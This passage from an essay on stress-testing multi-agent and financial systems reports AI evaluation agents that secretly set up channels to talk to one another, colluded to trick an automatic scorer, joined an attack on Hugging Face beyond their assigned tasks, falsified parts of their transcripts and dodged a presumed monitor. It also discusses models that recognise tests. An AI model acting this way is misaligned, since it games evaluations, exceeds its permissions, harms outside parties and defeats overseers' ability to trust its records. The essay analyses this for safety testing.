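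Less than four months before the crash of May 2010, the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) from the SEC, the US stock market regulator, asked whether many trading firms with similar strategies could lose money together, get into financial trouble and cause large price swings. In May, prices collapsed without the fast traders first getting into financial trouble. The SEC had also noted that share trading ran smoothly during the 2008 crisis, and asked whether this meant that the risk was under control. Regulators knew about the general danger but apparently had not identified the particular sequence of events that led to the crash. No system-wide test had covered that sequence, so this was a failure to foresee the crash rather than a wrong test result.

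After 2010, regulators introduced automatic halts for individual shares and funds whose prices moved too far. These halts then caused an unexpected problem, which fits Perrow's warning about safety devices. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 halts, many of them in funds that hold a basket of shares. So many halts made it hard for traders to work out what the baskets were worth, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. Encyclopedia.pub describes the new rules as inadequate to protect investors that day.

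Such warnings look more useful in hindsight than they were at the time. The SEC's document contained dozens of questions, and most of the dangers it raised did not cause a crash that year. Judging whether regulators could have foreseen the Flash Crash also requires counting the warnings of problems that did not occur.

### Agents that found one another

AI agents can also create links that did not exist when the tester mapped the system. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in an evaluation of their hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry for the AI evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days,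 and some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the evaluation, and they looked for a way to trick the automatic scorer. The attack seems to have been meant mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some ran experiments that produced information for the group but could have made them fail their own task, and one agent coordinated hundreds of others.

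A test of one agent could not have revealed this behaviour, and a test of a hundred might not have either. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start such a channel. The chance of including such an agent is 1% in a test of 100 agents and 86% in a launch of 20,000.

Agents can also influence one another gradually. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that agents that copy their peers cause more harm in total than they would if each acted alone. Suppose 2% of agents would take a harmful action whatever the others did, and each percentage point of agents taking it leads another half a point to join. The share taking the action settles at 4%. If a crisis makes the agents copy one another more, so that each point adds 0.8, the share settles at 10%, even though no agent has a new fault.

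Researchers had already listed this general kind of failure. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three:

| Kind of failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal get in each other's way | Driverless cars from one company block one another |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals harm each other or use up a shared resource | Sixty hospitals' purchasing agents empty the saline warehouse |
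| Collusion | Agents cooperate when people do not want them to | OpenAI's agents work together to trick the scorer |

They also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely, including feedback between agents and groups that gain abilities their members lack. A scenario author could use both lists for ideas. But a tester could not learn from the word "collusion" which shared software to check, or that hundreds of agents will join in. One of the investigators wrote an essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The general type of mechanism was already known but its details were not, much as with the Flash Crash.

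The incident may not be typical, because the agents had a hacking task and one of the models involved was an unusually persistent internal one. The evidence also has gaps, since the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, did not have all the messages, and relied heavily on often-unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts they assessed contained small passages that agents had falsified. Anyone testing agents in a simulation therefore needs records that the agents cannot alter.

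### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may act differently if it detects that it is being evaluated. Breeden cited evidence of this in June 2026 and asked how authorities would cope if models became harder to evaluate and control. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. If shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then.

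A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave better in it, but if it does, running more copies won't make the test more reliable. Forty trading agents built on the same model could all hold their positions in a simulated crash and all sell in a real one, so the test would underestimate the selling at every firm. Agents can also react to a test that doesn't exist. OpenAI's agents went to great lengths to get round a check of their transcripts that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up.

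Testers can reduce the problem by replaying real requests, avoiding obvious signs of a simulation and comparing the results with logs of normal work. The comparison is weakest for crises, because normal work includes few of them.

### Four replies to the sceptics

Defenders of scenario tests reply that a test can target a condition shared by many failures. Power engineers do this when they test whether the grid would survive losing a line, regardless of whether lightning or a digger caused the loss. This reply has the best evidence. Borio and colleagues compare a financial crisis to a tsunami that hits everyone rather than a row of dominoes, because shared exposures cause most of the damage. They also report that unusually fast growth in credit and property prices gave a fairly reliable warning a few years ahead, even in data that researchers had not used to build the indicator. For AI, a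 tester could assume that a shared model fails, or that agents meant to be isolated can communicate, without explaining how. But someone still has to recognise the condition. Planners in Virginia did not list the data centres' common backup settings until after about 1,500 megawatts of demand had dropped off the grid.

Reverse stress tests avoid only some of the limits of the author's imagination. Defenders point out that they need no trigger, but testers still have to choose the final failure and need a sound model to work back from it. A reverse test that used OFHEO's outdated default rates would have indicated that only a huge fall in house prices could make Fannie Mae fail. Borio and colleagues suggest treating an unrealistically distant breaking point as a warning about the model. They knew of no authority that had used breaking-point tests for financial stability by 2012, so their suggestion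 is sensible but has little evidence behind it.

Simulations can reveal behaviour that nobody wrote into them, such as the shopping agents' habit of taking the first offer. OpenAI's evaluation did so too, although a real company was attacked in the process. It is less clear whether simulated reactions match those in a real crisis. Borio and colleagues doubt that testers can learn much by collecting firms' reactions and feeding them back in rounds, because firms may misreport what they would do and their behaviour changes from one crisis to the next. The Bank of England has since used such rounds and found the "jump to illiquidity" in corporate bonds, but there has been no comparable crisis against which to check that finding. Running firms' actual agents would avoid misreporting by managers, but the models may still recognise a test and behave differently.

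People who have practised responding to emergencies may cope better with one that nobody foresaw. In July 1989 an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, a failure considered so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it. They steered with the remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. The captain largely credited training in how a crew shares information and decides together. But an instructor who happened to be on board had studied a similar accident in Japan and practised for it in a simulator, so rehearsing a specific scenario may have helped too. A single case is weak evidence, and studies of exercises rarely track how participants perform in real emergencies.

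Practice also does not help if the harm is over before anyone can act. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring and emergency controls cannot prevent an irreversible harm that happens in a single step. Only earlier changes can, such as removing an agent's ability to take that step or limiting how many firms depend on one model. They assume that no control can intercept the action, so their result applies to a payment that nobody can recall but not to an order that a warehouse can still cancel.

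### Predictions that can fail

Testers could settle much of this dispute by recording their predictions before incidents happen. For each prediction, they should specify the systems involved, the link between them, the expected harm and its probability over the coming year. "AI agents may behave unexpectedly" would not count, because almost any incident would match it. After each incident, people who did not write the predictions would decide whether any prediction had described the mechanism, only the general condition, or neither.

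False alarms have to count as well. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A tester who gave an event a 40% chance scores 0.36 if it happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. A tester who gave every imaginable failure a high probability would therefore get a bad average.

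The predictions should also be compared with a simple alternative, such as a list of the suppliers with the most customers. *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, by Acharya, Engle and Pierret, compared official bank tests with a simple method that used public market data. Both produced similar estimates of losses, but the official tests called for much less capital. A similar comparison for AI could show one group of forecasters a sector's stress-test results and another group only its list of suppliers. If the first group predicted future incidents no better than the second, the tests would have added little information about them.

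Component failures and interaction failures need separate scores because sceptics accept that scenarios can anticipate component failures. Suppose sceptics expect testers to predict 20% of interaction failures, while defenders expect 50%. After 20 interaction failures, a sector could accept the defenders' view if testers had predicted at least seven, and otherwise the sceptics' view. The chance of accepting the wrong view would be below 9%, whichever was correct. One sector might need many years to record 20 interaction failures, so several would have to pool their records.

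They would also need reliable accounts of what went wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether an agent's misbehaviour emerged suddenly or came from particular training, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Without one, a company could call a failure unforeseeable even if its own staff had predicted it.

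A quicker experiment would not have to wait for real harm. One team could build a simulated sector with 20 hidden weaknesses that arise from interaction, and a second team, knowing nothing about them, could design and run the stress tests. The result would probably overstate how well testers find such weaknesses, because the first team could hide only those that someone had imagined. If the testers still found only two of the 20, a pass would be as uninformative as the sceptics say, and the sector would do better to spend its money on slower automation, spare staff and fewer shared models than on more scenarios.
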